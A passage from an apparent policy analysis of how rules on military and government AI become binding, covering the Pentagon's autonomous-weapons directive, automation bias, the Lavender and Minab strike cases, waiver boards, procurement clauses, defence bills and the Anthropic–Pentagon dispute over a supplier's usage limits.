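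Under the directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if its operator selects a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class, such as any tank of a given model, doesn't count, so a weapon that picks its own targets from a class is autonomous. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attack, provided they fire at objects such as missiles, not people. For these systems, the appropriate level of judgement may be just the decision to switch them on.

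The classification also depends on intention, since a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" what an operator has selected. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes weapons that could act autonomously but that the military fields as semi-autonomous only because of policy. Commanders need specific approval to use such a weapon autonomously, but the hardware does not have to change.

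In a third situation, the system ranks vessels and the officer picks. The officer can choose only among the vessels on the screen, though picking may seem to involve more judgement than answering yes or no. If the screen shows the top 100, the officer can do nothing about a smuggler ranked 4,000th. The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find potential targets, point them out to operators and prioritise selected targets, as long as the operator keeps control of the final selection.

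Finally, some systems only advise. For example, a planning program proposes a building as a target, a person approves it, and a ship fires a guided missile at the coordinates. The missile is a weapon and follows an operator's selection, so it easily meets the directive. The planning program is arguably not a weapon, in which case the directive's standard on human judgement doesn't apply to it, even though the program shaped the person's judgement. The law of war and the Pentagon's five ethical principles still apply to the program.

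*Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that the directive should cover software that commands weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But its proposed definition depends on whether a system selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator". A program that recommends a target and waits for approval could fall outside that definition, even though CSIS also wants to include any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill.

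### Whether people correct machines

All four arrangements rely on a person to notice when the machine is wrong. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily. The opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official whose task in 2022 was to update Directive 3000.09, has studied both too little trust in AI and too much. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), he and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context, with advice from either a person or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and the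 adviser's stated competence also affected the results. The participants were members of the public at no risk, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a watch room. Even so, a service that relies on a short course to solve the problem could move its officers from too little trust to too much.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies. Some prohibited decisions made "solely" by a machine, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some demanded "meaningful" human input. Green concluded from the available experiments that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because a human in the process makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and takes the blame when it fails. He proposed requiring an agency to show evidence that its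 form of oversight works before it uses the algorithm.

A rule requiring human judgement sets a high bar, and how well people meet it varies with the organisation around them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the US Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three crew members. The paper links the difference between the two systems partly to how much each service taught its operators to rely on automation. Two case studies can't isolate the cause, but they suggest that requiring a human to decide means different things in organisations with different habits.

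### Lavender

The most detailed allegations about hurried human review concern Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. They also said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male.

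The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

The military's acknowledgement establishes that such a database existed and that analysts used it. The 20 seconds, the error rate and the number of names rest on the officers' testimony. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours; at ten minutes each, it would take more than 6,000 hours. Both accounts of the review could be true, since an army can require an independent examination while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name. This is easy when the rule doesn't specify what an examination consists of.

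### The 2026 Iran campaign

The United States used AI far more openly in its war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strikes, according to a summary by Particle News. NOTUS cites a reported 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours, which Anthropic's model Claude reportedly helped to organise. That averages one attack every 86 seconds, but reviewers may have had longer than that for each target, because many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before.

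On the first day, a missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults were killed, according to KEYT; The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. It also reported a US military investigation's preliminary finding that American forces carried out the attack. The building had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and the targeting data was out of date.

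Claims about why nobody caught the error are less certain, and most come from unnamed sources:

- Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.
- The Decoder, relaying the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that the military missed a database note identifying the building as a school.
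- The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources alleged that officials had ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence again.

Nobody has publicly shown that an AI model chose the school. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* repeats a *Wall Street Journal* report that the US command in the region used Anthropic's models for "target identification" during the campaign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know whether they played any part in this strike. He also said the strike would not have crossed the company's red lines in any case, because "a human made that final call, not Claude", as Amnesty International USA quotes him.

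More than 120 days after the strike, the administration had not formally released any findings from the official inquiry or directly accepted blame, the Associated Press (2026) found. In March, the White House said that the investigation was continuing and that the United States "does not target civilians", Michigan Public (2026) reported. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general from outside the regional command. Lawmakers say that he submitted a first version in April and that the command then kept it, according to Egypt Independent. An official quoted by KEYT attributed the delay to the need to look further into failures that went back years.

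Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using old intelligence shows a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the law of war requires. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) quotes the writer Kevin Baker, who blames both the people who didn't update the database and those who built a targeting system so fast that the mistake became deadly. Semafor's sources and Baker disagree about how much the technology matters, but on either account a person made the decision. The strike that killed the children would probably have satisfied Directive 3000.09.

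### Making the rule checkable

A commissioning body could make the rule stricter by setting limits on four things. The invented coast guard might start with time. If each proposal needs at least two minutes, two officers can handle at most 60 an hour, and the rule has to settle what happens to the other 40. The safe default is that nobody boards those vessels until an officer has reviewed the proposals. The log of when an officer opened and decided each proposal would be the evidence, although it wouldn't show whether the officer spent that time reading carefully.

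More time wouldn't have helped a reviewer in Minab who had only the old record. The coast guard should therefore also require the screen to show the age of each piece of information, when someone last verified it, and any evidence against the proposal. It could block approval when a vessel's registration data is more than a year old, until someone rechecks the data.

A low rejection rate is a useful warning sign. In the invented trial, 78 of every 100 flagged vessels turned out to be clean, so officers who approve 99 out of 100 proposals add almost nothing. If they could recognise half of the clean vessels without clearing any offenders, they would reject 39 proposals, and the share of boardings that found an offence would rise from 22 to 36 per cent. But an officer who rejected 39 at random would let eight or nine offenders go and leave the share at 22 per cent. Because a rejection quota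 would reward random rejections, the coast guard should instead slip in test proposals with known errors and count how many its officers catch.

The same check makes sense for military systems. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures are old. A low rejection rate now could mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its output, and the rate alone can't show which.

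Watch officers also need the authority to reject a proposal without a superior's permission, and a superior who overrules a rejection should have to record a reason. If the head of operations judges officers by the number of boardings, they will rarely use this authority.

Directive 3000.09 already contains parts of such a rule. Operators must get clear feedback on a weapon's status and clear procedures for switching it on and off, and two Pentagon offices must write "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles. A Senate committee's defence bill would add records of how a system selected its targets. Horowitz told NOTUS that officials had drafted the directive so that it could adapt to new technology. That is a fair reason to keep numbers out of a document that covers both drones and ship defences, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the rules for a particular system.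 The Cove offers five draft procedures for individual military units because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

### The cost in speed

Soldiers may reasonably object that such limits can get people killed. An anti-ship missile that flies at 300 metres per second and appears 30 kilometres away arrives in 100 seconds, before a crew with a two-minute minimum for review could respond. Republican Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American policy must also take account of what adversaries bring to the battle, and an army that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. Witnesses before Congress in September 2026, by contrast, warned that human approval may no longer amount to control as AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

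The objection is strongest for defence against an attack under way, where the directive already relaxes its review, and much weaker for strikes on buildings that have stood in the same place for years. Commanders may want to hit many such targets on the first day, before the enemy can react, but staff can check fixed sites before the campaign starts. If there are too few staff to check them all, the commander can shorten the list or accept unchecked strikes, and should have to sign for that choice.

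Raising the review time from 72 seconds to two minutes would do little harm to the coast guard's work. A smuggler's speedboat at 40 knots would travel about half a nautical mile further in that time. A patrol can usually make up that distance, and where it can't, the head of operations could set a shorter review time for fast boats alone.

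## What makes a guideline binding

The invented coast guard has a rule that the watch commander must switch the system off after ten minutes without ship positions. Suppose a commander leaves it running for an hour. Whether the rule is binding depends largely on what happens next, and four questions help to settle that:

1. Who has the duty?
2. When does the duty apply?
3. What follows from a breach?
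4. Who, other than the person with the duty, decides whether there was a breach?

So far the coast guard's rule covers only the first two questions. To cover the others, an analyst outside the patrol command could compare the log of feed failures with the switch log every week, and an inspector could take a commander who ignored the rule off watch duty. Without the analyst, commanders would judge their own conduct, and almost any of them could find a good reason for having left the system on during a busy night.

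A binding rule may still ask for very little. If the commander only had to "consider" switching off, the coast guard could answer all four questions and the rule would change nothing. With that caution, these are the usual answers for the main kinds of instrument:

| Instrument | Who has the duty | When it applies | What follows from a breach | Who else decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published principles | The organisation as a whole | Always, in general terms | Criticism | Nobody with power to act |
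| Internal directive | Named officials and their staff | At set points, such as before fielding | Correction or discipline, if a superior wants it | A superior, who may also be able to waive the rule |
| Permission to operate | The team that wants to use the system | Before use, and again at renewal | The system stays off | The official who signs |
| Contract term | Whichever party made the promise | While the contract runs | Withheld payment, termination or damages | The other party, then perhaps a court |
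| Statute | Whoever the law names | From the date the law sets | Whatever the law provides, often only pressure from the legislature | Legislators, auditors, sometimes courts |

### Principles, directives and permissions

The Pentagon's five ethical principles are weak on the last two questions, because they apply to everyone in the department and no official is responsible for ruling that a project has broken one. Publishing them still has some effect, because it gives outsiders a standard to cite. For example, GAO could ask ten project officials about the department's tenets only because the department had written them down.

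Internal directives are more exact. Directive 3000.09 names the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon and the two points at which they must do so. But an internal rule doesn't bind the person who can change it, and the deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. An internal rule also doesn't directly bind a company, which owes the department only what its contract and the law require.

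Britain's JSP 936 is an internal rule too. Part 1 of a Joint Service Publication contains directions that the defence ministry's staff must follow, and JSP 936 requires the ministry's organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI. That answers the first question better than a list of principles does. The third question is harder, because a team that can't yet comply only has to give its superiors a plan, and someone has to care whether the team carries it out.

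A permission requirement works differently from an ordinary rule because the system may not run until someone approves it. Before a US government system runs on an official network, it normally needs an authorisation to operate, which is a senior official's signed decision to accept the security risk. The team that wants the system in service therefore has to seek that official's approval, whereas enforcing an ordinary rule depends on an inspector finding the breach.

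Authorisations to operate cover security, so a system can hold one and still lead to too many searches of innocent fishing crews. The invented coast guard could make its cap on wrongful flags a condition of a similar permission that has an expiry date. If nobody produced the monthly figures, the permission would lapse without anyone having to accuse the head of operations of wrongdoing.

### The January 2026 strategy memo

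The Department of War (2026) set out its current approach to rules for AI in a January 9 strategy memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. The memo calls for an "AI-first" force and sets up seven "pace-setting projects", each under one accountable leader. The projects range from office software to AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

Three of the memo's orders affect the ethical rules. Hegseth told the department to remove "blockers", which he said included authorisations to operate, testing and certification, and contracting. He had the under secretary for research and engineering set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with "authority to waive non-statutory requirements". In principle, the board can waive any rule the department has made for itself, including the tenets that put the ethical principles into practice. The memo sets no test that a waiver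 must meet and no expiry date, and it does not require waivers to be published or reported to Congress.

The memo also restated what "responsible AI" means, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He said the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that gets in the way of objectively truthful answers, and must use models free of usage-policy limits on lawful military applications. The AI office had 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. Contracts for AI services had to include "any lawful use" language within 180 days, and this order led to a public dispute with one supplier.

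The memo doesn't mention the five ethical principles of 2020, so it neither repeals nor reaffirms them. Its third order may affect them more than this omission, because it requires the AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memo. An official revising the toolkit would have to decide, for instance, whether questions about bias count as the "social ideology" that Hegseth wanted out. On a plain reading, a cap on how often a system wrongly flags fishing boats has nothing to do with tuning a model's answers, but a cautious official might still delete the question about it.

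Judged by the four questions, the memo's demands for speed are much more binding than the department's ethical principles. An office that refuses a data request from the AI office must justify the refusal to the under secretary within seven days, and he can fix the problem or take it to the deputy secretary. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will have their funding reviewed. The AI office ranks a wider set of projects by speed and impact and reports on them every month. A programme manager may therefore never hear about skipping a worksheet on harms, but will hear about being slow within weeks, from someone with power over the budget.

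### Speed and its critics

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Commercial models improve so quickly that a long approval process can deliver a tool already out of date. He wants small teams to put software in operators' hands, collect feedback within days and correct it. This argument has some merit. Office testing can miss faults that soldiers find in an afternoon, and a unit without a useful tool also runs a risk, although that risk won't appear in a safety review. Some of the department's rules were written for older technology, and a board that can remove a pointless rule in a month is better than a committee that takes two years.

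Scholars of government procurement object to the way the memo does this. The feature comment *Governance as a "Blocker"* argues that the memo turns oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate away. It also argues that contracting officers must now judge "model objectivity" without a definition or a method, and must use more discretion just as retirements, buyouts and job cuts are thinning out their profession. Bad waivers are therefore becoming harder to notice as the power to waive rules grows. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, adds that the memo treats governance as an obstacle to deployment while leaving more and more of it to individual deals.

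Much of this disagreement depends on whether a mistake can be undone. Fast release and quick correction suit a program that drafts routine emails, because someone can rewrite a bad draft, but they suit targeting much less well. The memo doesn't distinguish between these uses, and the same board can waive requirements for both. The critics' case is also incomplete, because it rests on what the board may do, and waiving a duplicate form would harm no one. The board could answer much of the criticism by publishing what it waives, for how long and why, with a classified annex where needed.

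### Rules for civilian agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, set such terms for waivers in civilian government in its April 2025 memo M-25-21, which concerns "high-impact" AI. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers, defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, essential services, health or public safety. An American civilian version of the coast guard's system would probably qualify, since the score largely determines whom a patrol stops and searches.

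For high-impact AI, M-25-21 sets seven minimum practices:

- testing before deployment
- a written impact assessment
- monitoring once the system is in use
- training for the people who operate it
- human oversight and accountability
- a way for affected people to appeal or seek a remedy
- feedback from users and the public

An agency's chief AI officer may waive a practice for a particular system only after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency then tracks the waiver, reports it to OMB and publishes a summary. This power is far narrower than the Barrier Removal Board's, though the officer still works for the agency that wants the waiver. The memo doesn't cover national security systems.

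Canada went further by requiring approval from outside the department for the systems that could do the most damage. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions about people or help officials make them. The responsible official must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before the system goes into production, and must publish the result. The answers put the system on one of four levels. At the two higher levels a human must make the final decision, and a system at the top level also needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that issued the directive. However, the responsible official fills in the questionnaire, and optimistic answers can keep a system off the top level.

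OMB took a different approach in December 2025 with M-26-04, which covers how agencies buy large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The memo implements a presidential order against "woke AI" and sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means that a model answers factual questions accurately and indicates when an answer is uncertain. "Ideological neutrality" means that it doesn't slant its answers towards a political dogma. Agencies must include both principles in new contracts as conditions of eligibility and payment.

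The Department of Energy shows how this works in practice. Its letter of May 8, 2026 contains a ready-made contract clause under which the contractor must:

- document the model's known weaknesses
- test it for bias and supply summary results on request
- give written notice before material changes that are likely to affect the accuracy, neutrality or safety of its output
- recheck compliance every year, unless the government sets another interval

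If the government "reasonably determines" that the contractor has materially failed to comply, it sends a written notice and sets a period for the contractor to fix the failure at its own expense. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future bids or pursue termination. The clause also applies to every subcontractor.

All four questions have an answer here, so the clause is one of the clearest cases of an AI principle becoming binding. Its standard is still vague, because it forbids "systematically" favouring a side but sets no figure. One of the suggested tests uses "prompt pairs", two requests that differ only in, say, the party they mention. Suppose a model declines to write a campaign speech for one party in 2 of 100 attempts and for the other in 9. A contracting officer has to decide whether that difference is systematic or due to chance,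 and a supplier could reasonably want to know the answer before signing.

The letter has large gaps in coverage too. It doesn't yet apply to management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run the department's national laboratories. It also doesn't apply to national security systems, although it encourages officials to follow it there where practicable. A footnote refers them to the Pentagon's Responsible AI pathway, the intelligence agencies' principles and Directive 3000.09 for those systems.

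Under a standard contract clause, a company can lose money if its chatbot used at the Energy Department gives slanted answers. The principle that military AI be "equitable" depends on documents that have no such clause. Neutrality is, if anything, harder to measure than equity, but it became a contract requirement because a president wanted it in contracts and his budget office told agencies to put it there.

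### Contracts and late remedies

The force of a contract term depends on the type of contract. Standard US procurement follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a rulebook with standard clauses and a set process for disputes. The government can order changes or end a contract for its own convenience, which no ordinary customer can do. In return, the Contract Disputes Act gives the contractor a way to get a decision and usually money. But as Tillipman explains, the contractor must normally keep working during the dispute and seek relief afterwards.

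Other transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's 2025 awards to the makers of general models, fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, and the Contract Disputes Act doesn't apply to them. The parties can copy the Act's procedures into their agreement, but they don't have to. A supplier might get better protection than the standard clauses offer if it has a strong bargaining position, or none if it signs in a hurry. The public rarely sees the full text, so outsiders often can't tell what protection a supplier got.

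Either way, the remedy tends to come late. A supplier that believes the government has used its model for something the contract forbids can complain, claim money or leave, but by then the use has taken place. The supplier may not even be able to leave. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. The government can also act against a supplier outside the contract, as the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic showed.

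The government is better placed when the supplier is at fault, because it holds the money and can switch the system off, but a contractual remedy is slower than an operating constraint. Suppose an update to the invented coast guard's system removes the separate cut-off score for fishing boats, and searches of innocent fishing crews rise from 25 a day back to 48. The analyst sees the rise in the monthly figures after 30 days. If the contract then gives the integrator another 30 days to fix the fault, patrols will have carried out 1,380 extra searches before the coast guard can withhold a payment. Under the operating constraint, watch officers stop using the scores for fishing boats as soon as a month's figures are too high, which halves the extra searches to 690. To get well below 690, the coast guard would need weekly figures or an automatic alarm.

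The fishermen get nothing under either version of the contract because they aren't parties to it. Unless some other law gives them a claim, the coast guard could recover its money while they bear the cost of 1,380 lost catches. Tillipman, who calls this approach "regulation by contract", makes the related point that a contract, unlike a statute, binds only those who signed it.

An integrator complicates matters because there are then at least two contracts. In the invented case, the coast guard's contract with the integrator caps the ratio at 1.25, but the integrator's contract with the supplier is an ordinary commercial licence that lets the supplier update its model at any time. If an update pushes the ratio to 2, the integrator is in breach of its contract with the coast guard, even though it changed nothing and may not know how to repair the fault. The supplier is not in breach, and the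 coast guard has no agreement with it, although it is the only company that could explain what happened.

The same split works against a developer that wants to limit how the government uses its model. Its restrictions may exist only in its agreement with the integrator, and the integrator has little reason to sue its best customer over them. Tillipman notes that the developer's own agreement with the government may therefore not determine how people use the model in the field.

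The Energy Department's clause deals with part of this by passing the duties down through every tier. It also requires a contractor that builds on someone else's model to report, on request, what it changed and how that is likely to affect the model's behaviour. The equivalent for the coast guard would be to require the supplier to give the integrator notice of any new version and keep the old one available until the analyst has checked the ratio. A large AI company may refuse to do that for a small customer, so it is better to find out before the contract is signed.

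### What the 2026 defence act requires

The Barrier Removal Board can waive every instrument in the table except a statute. Congress passes one such statute, the National Defense Authorization Act, each year to set policy for the armed forces and authorise their spending. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on December 18, 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them intended to speed up adoption.

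One of them is a simple prohibition. Section 1532 bars the department from buying or using AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. An inspector can check that without any theory of ethics. The sections nearer to ethics mostly tell officials to produce something by a date:

- Section 1533 sets up a team, led by the department's AI office, to write a standard way of assessing AI models, including their "compliance with ethical principles". The framework is due by June 1, 2027, and the department must have assessed its major systems by January 1, 2028.
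- Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to prepare for far more advanced AI, including policy on human decision-making and the prevention of misuse. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.
- Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI covering threats such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with what a model learns from. The department must then apply it to contractors through procurement rules or similar action, after weighing the cost of delay against the security benefit.
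- Section 1061 requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified and must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though secret details can go in an annex.

Section 1533 comes closest to turning the five principles into requirements a project can fail. But Congress set no thresholds and left the department to write its own test. Basumallik and colleagues think this is partly reasonable, since figures fixed in law go out of date. They worry more about the timetable, because new models come out many times a year. They also point to the definition of a "major" system, which must be in operational use and have at least 500 users a year. The duty to assess major systems would therefore not cover a targeting tool with 40 expert users, even though such a tool could be far more dangerous than a chatbot with a million.

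Section 1061 changes no standard, but it may be the most effective of the four because an official who signs a waiver knows that Congress will read the reason within a month. It builds on earlier acts that required briefings on changes to the directive and annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. Basumallik and colleagues found that the section has a loophole, because nobody has to tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end. The section also covers only the one directive, so it would not require a notice if the Barrier Removal Board waived a testing rule or one of the Responsible AI tenets for a system outside the directive.

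If the department misses a deadline, the consequences are mostly political. Legislators can write letters, hold hearings, demand briefings or restrict money, so enforcing a duty of this kind can depend on whether one senator stays interested. The committee on advanced AI was due to exist by April 1, 2026, and in March Senator Jim Banks asked for a staff briefing on the plans within 60 days. By June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign of whether the committee existed, although the law didn't require the department to announce it.

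### The 2027 bill

Some senators wanted to go much further in the next year's act. On June 8, 2026, the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). The Arms Control Association reports that two days later the Senate Armed Services Committee, with its Republican majority's agreement, finished a draft defence bill, part of which largely followed their text. The committee's summary described this part as putting the department's review process for autonomous weapons and AI into statute.

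The committee's version would have required that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from Directive 3000.09, and that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Another bill in the U.S. Congress uses the same words about responsibility but makes it the personal duty of the Secretary of Defense. The committee added features an inspector could check for, including a way to stop the system and a fail-safe that returns it to manual control. Its version would also have banned the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon and set up a central record of failures and near misses. It still supported military AI, and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

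In that version, the answer to the fourth question was the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which would have had to confirm that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. According to the Arms Control Association, the department's budget request for the year proposed cutting that office's funds by two-thirds. A law could therefore assign the testing to an independent office that lacks the staff to do it.

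The best argument for putting the human judgement standard into statute is that it would place the standard beyond the authority of the Barrier Removal Board. It wouldn't make "appropriate" any clearer. Basumallik and colleagues also point out that the Senate version didn't mention the directive's own waiver process, so it was unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the review aside. They suggest a law that expires after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider it. That would guard against rules that outlive the technology, but it would also give opponents a regular chance to let them lapse.

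The House took a lighter approach, giving the department a year to update its own policy on autonomous weapons, with procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorise, supervise and end a use of force. Section titles from the House Armed Services Committee also include a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly. The House passed its bill on July 22. The Senate did not debate its committee's bill that month. A vote to take up the bill needs 60 in favour, and LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that it failed on July 14 by 50 to 46.

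Negotiators then worked from the Senate committee's draft and the House's bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the result on December 8. The announcement didn't list which AI provisions were kept. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keep some narrower items, such as autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a trial of automated data-security tools for AI systems, neither of which is a general rule on human judgement.

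The text released that day was still an unnumbered bill, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that each chamber had released a version. Until Congress passes a final text and the president signs it, the Senate committee's framework is a proposal, and the American standard on human judgement in the use of force remains an internal directive that the department can rewrite.

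## Lawful use and the supplier's own limits

A government can legally do some things that an AI company doesn't want its model to do. Suppose the invented coast guard wants to find small boats that carry no transponder. It buys phone location records from a data broker, and its AI system uses the phones on board to work out which boats are at sea. The coast guard's lawyers consider this legal, but the supplier's usage policy forbids customers from tracking people by their phones. Governments, suppliers and legal scholars disagree about whose rule should apply.

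### The government's case

The US administration's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Elected leaders, and the officials they appoint, decide within the law what force and surveillance the state may use.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use overrides their decision, although nobody elected it.
3. A supplier's limit could make a mission fail partway through.
4. The law should therefore be the only limit on how the government uses a model it buys.

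Anthropic accepts the first premise. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that military decisions belong to the department and not to private companies, but he didn't accept that a limit on a product amounts to a military decision.

Whether such a limit works as a veto depends on what else the government can buy. Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that he had many other vendors, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the dispute that followed. If he did, one company's refusal would delay the Pentagon and cost it money but wouldn't stop it. A refusal comes closer to a veto when the military relies on a single model, as commanders had reportedly come to rely on Claude.

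The fear that a model will fail partway through a mission has a weaker basis. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during combat. Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that the company can't do this. Once a Claude model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. The government's lawyers eventually stopped relying on this fear and argued instead that a future version might arrive with hidden faults.

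Michael also declared that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. A commander can't wait for a company to answer the phone while a missile is approaching, which is a good reason to reject real-time permission. A fixed limit known in advance causes less trouble, because planners can choose another tool before the operation starts.

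The administration could also argue that if four suppliers each had their own list of forbidden uses, an analyst would have to remember which tasks were allowed on which model, and might get it wrong under pressure.

The conclusion also assumes that the law already deals with what AI can do. Amodei's counterexample is that US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A few analysts could once read only a small part of such records. A capable model can combine them into pictures of millions of individual lives, although the law on buying them hasn't changed.

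DW reported that on the day Amodei published that example, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on social media that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal and that the military had no interest in it, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If the military has no interest in either, a contract could exclude both with little effect on its plans. The Pentagon's best reason for refusing may be that they are difficult to define. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the dispute could depend on what each side meant by "autonomous" and "surveillance". A vague ban could give a supplier grounds to object to ordinary operations.

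The user usually also decides what is lawful at the moment of use. Tillipman calls the government "the first and often only interpreter in the moment". In the coast guard example, tracking phones is "lawful" only in the sense that the coast guard's own lawyers think so. Inspectors, legislative committees and sometimes special courts also review surveillance, but no judge has to approve a purchase that needs no warrant, and people can't challenge the purchase of their records if they don't know about it.

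### The supplier's case

A supplier can argue for its own limits from different premises:

1. The company that trained a model knows better than its customers where the model is unreliable.
2. Some uses threaten rights that the law protects poorly.
3. A private company may decline to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe or wrong.
4. It may therefore sell to the government on condition that the government avoids those uses.

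Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons rests mostly on Amodei's argument that today's most advanced models aren't reliable enough to run them, so the limit could end when the technology improves. Amodei defined these as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. He thought they might one day prove critical to national defence, and said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

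The limit on mass domestic surveillance rests mostly on the second premise. A better model would strengthen the case for the limit, because it would assemble people's profiles faster and with fewer mistakes. Anthropic's knowledge of Claude gives it some authority on how often Claude makes errors, but no special authority on how much privacy Americans should have.

The government can also check a claim about reliability for itself. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before it goes into use. A commissioning body could ask the supplier for its evidence of failures, repeat the tests and adopt the supplier's limit as its own operating constraint. Nobody could then call the limit a supplier's veto, and it would apply to rival models with the same weakness.

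Critics object that nobody elected Anthropic either, and that its executives can change their minds. By early 2026 the executives had already agreed to drop most of the company's restrictions on military use. One reply is that declining to sell is different from governing, just as a printer who turns down a job doesn't censor anyone. This reply works well when customers have many suppliers to choose from, but if the only three companies with good enough models all refused the same lawful use, their refusal would have much the same effect as a law against it.

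One supplier's limit prevents little by itself when a rival is ready to sell. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Tillipman reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that at least one other company, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect offer to do whatever the government wanted. A supplier's refusal can still draw public attention to the issue. The publicity around Anthropic's refusal led hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees to sign a letter supporting its position, and the backlash pushed OpenAI to amend its terms.

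Anthropic also couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it couldn't have told whether the department was keeping to the limits. A supplier in that position depends on the customer's honesty, and contract remedies usually come late.

### Leaving it to legislatures and courts

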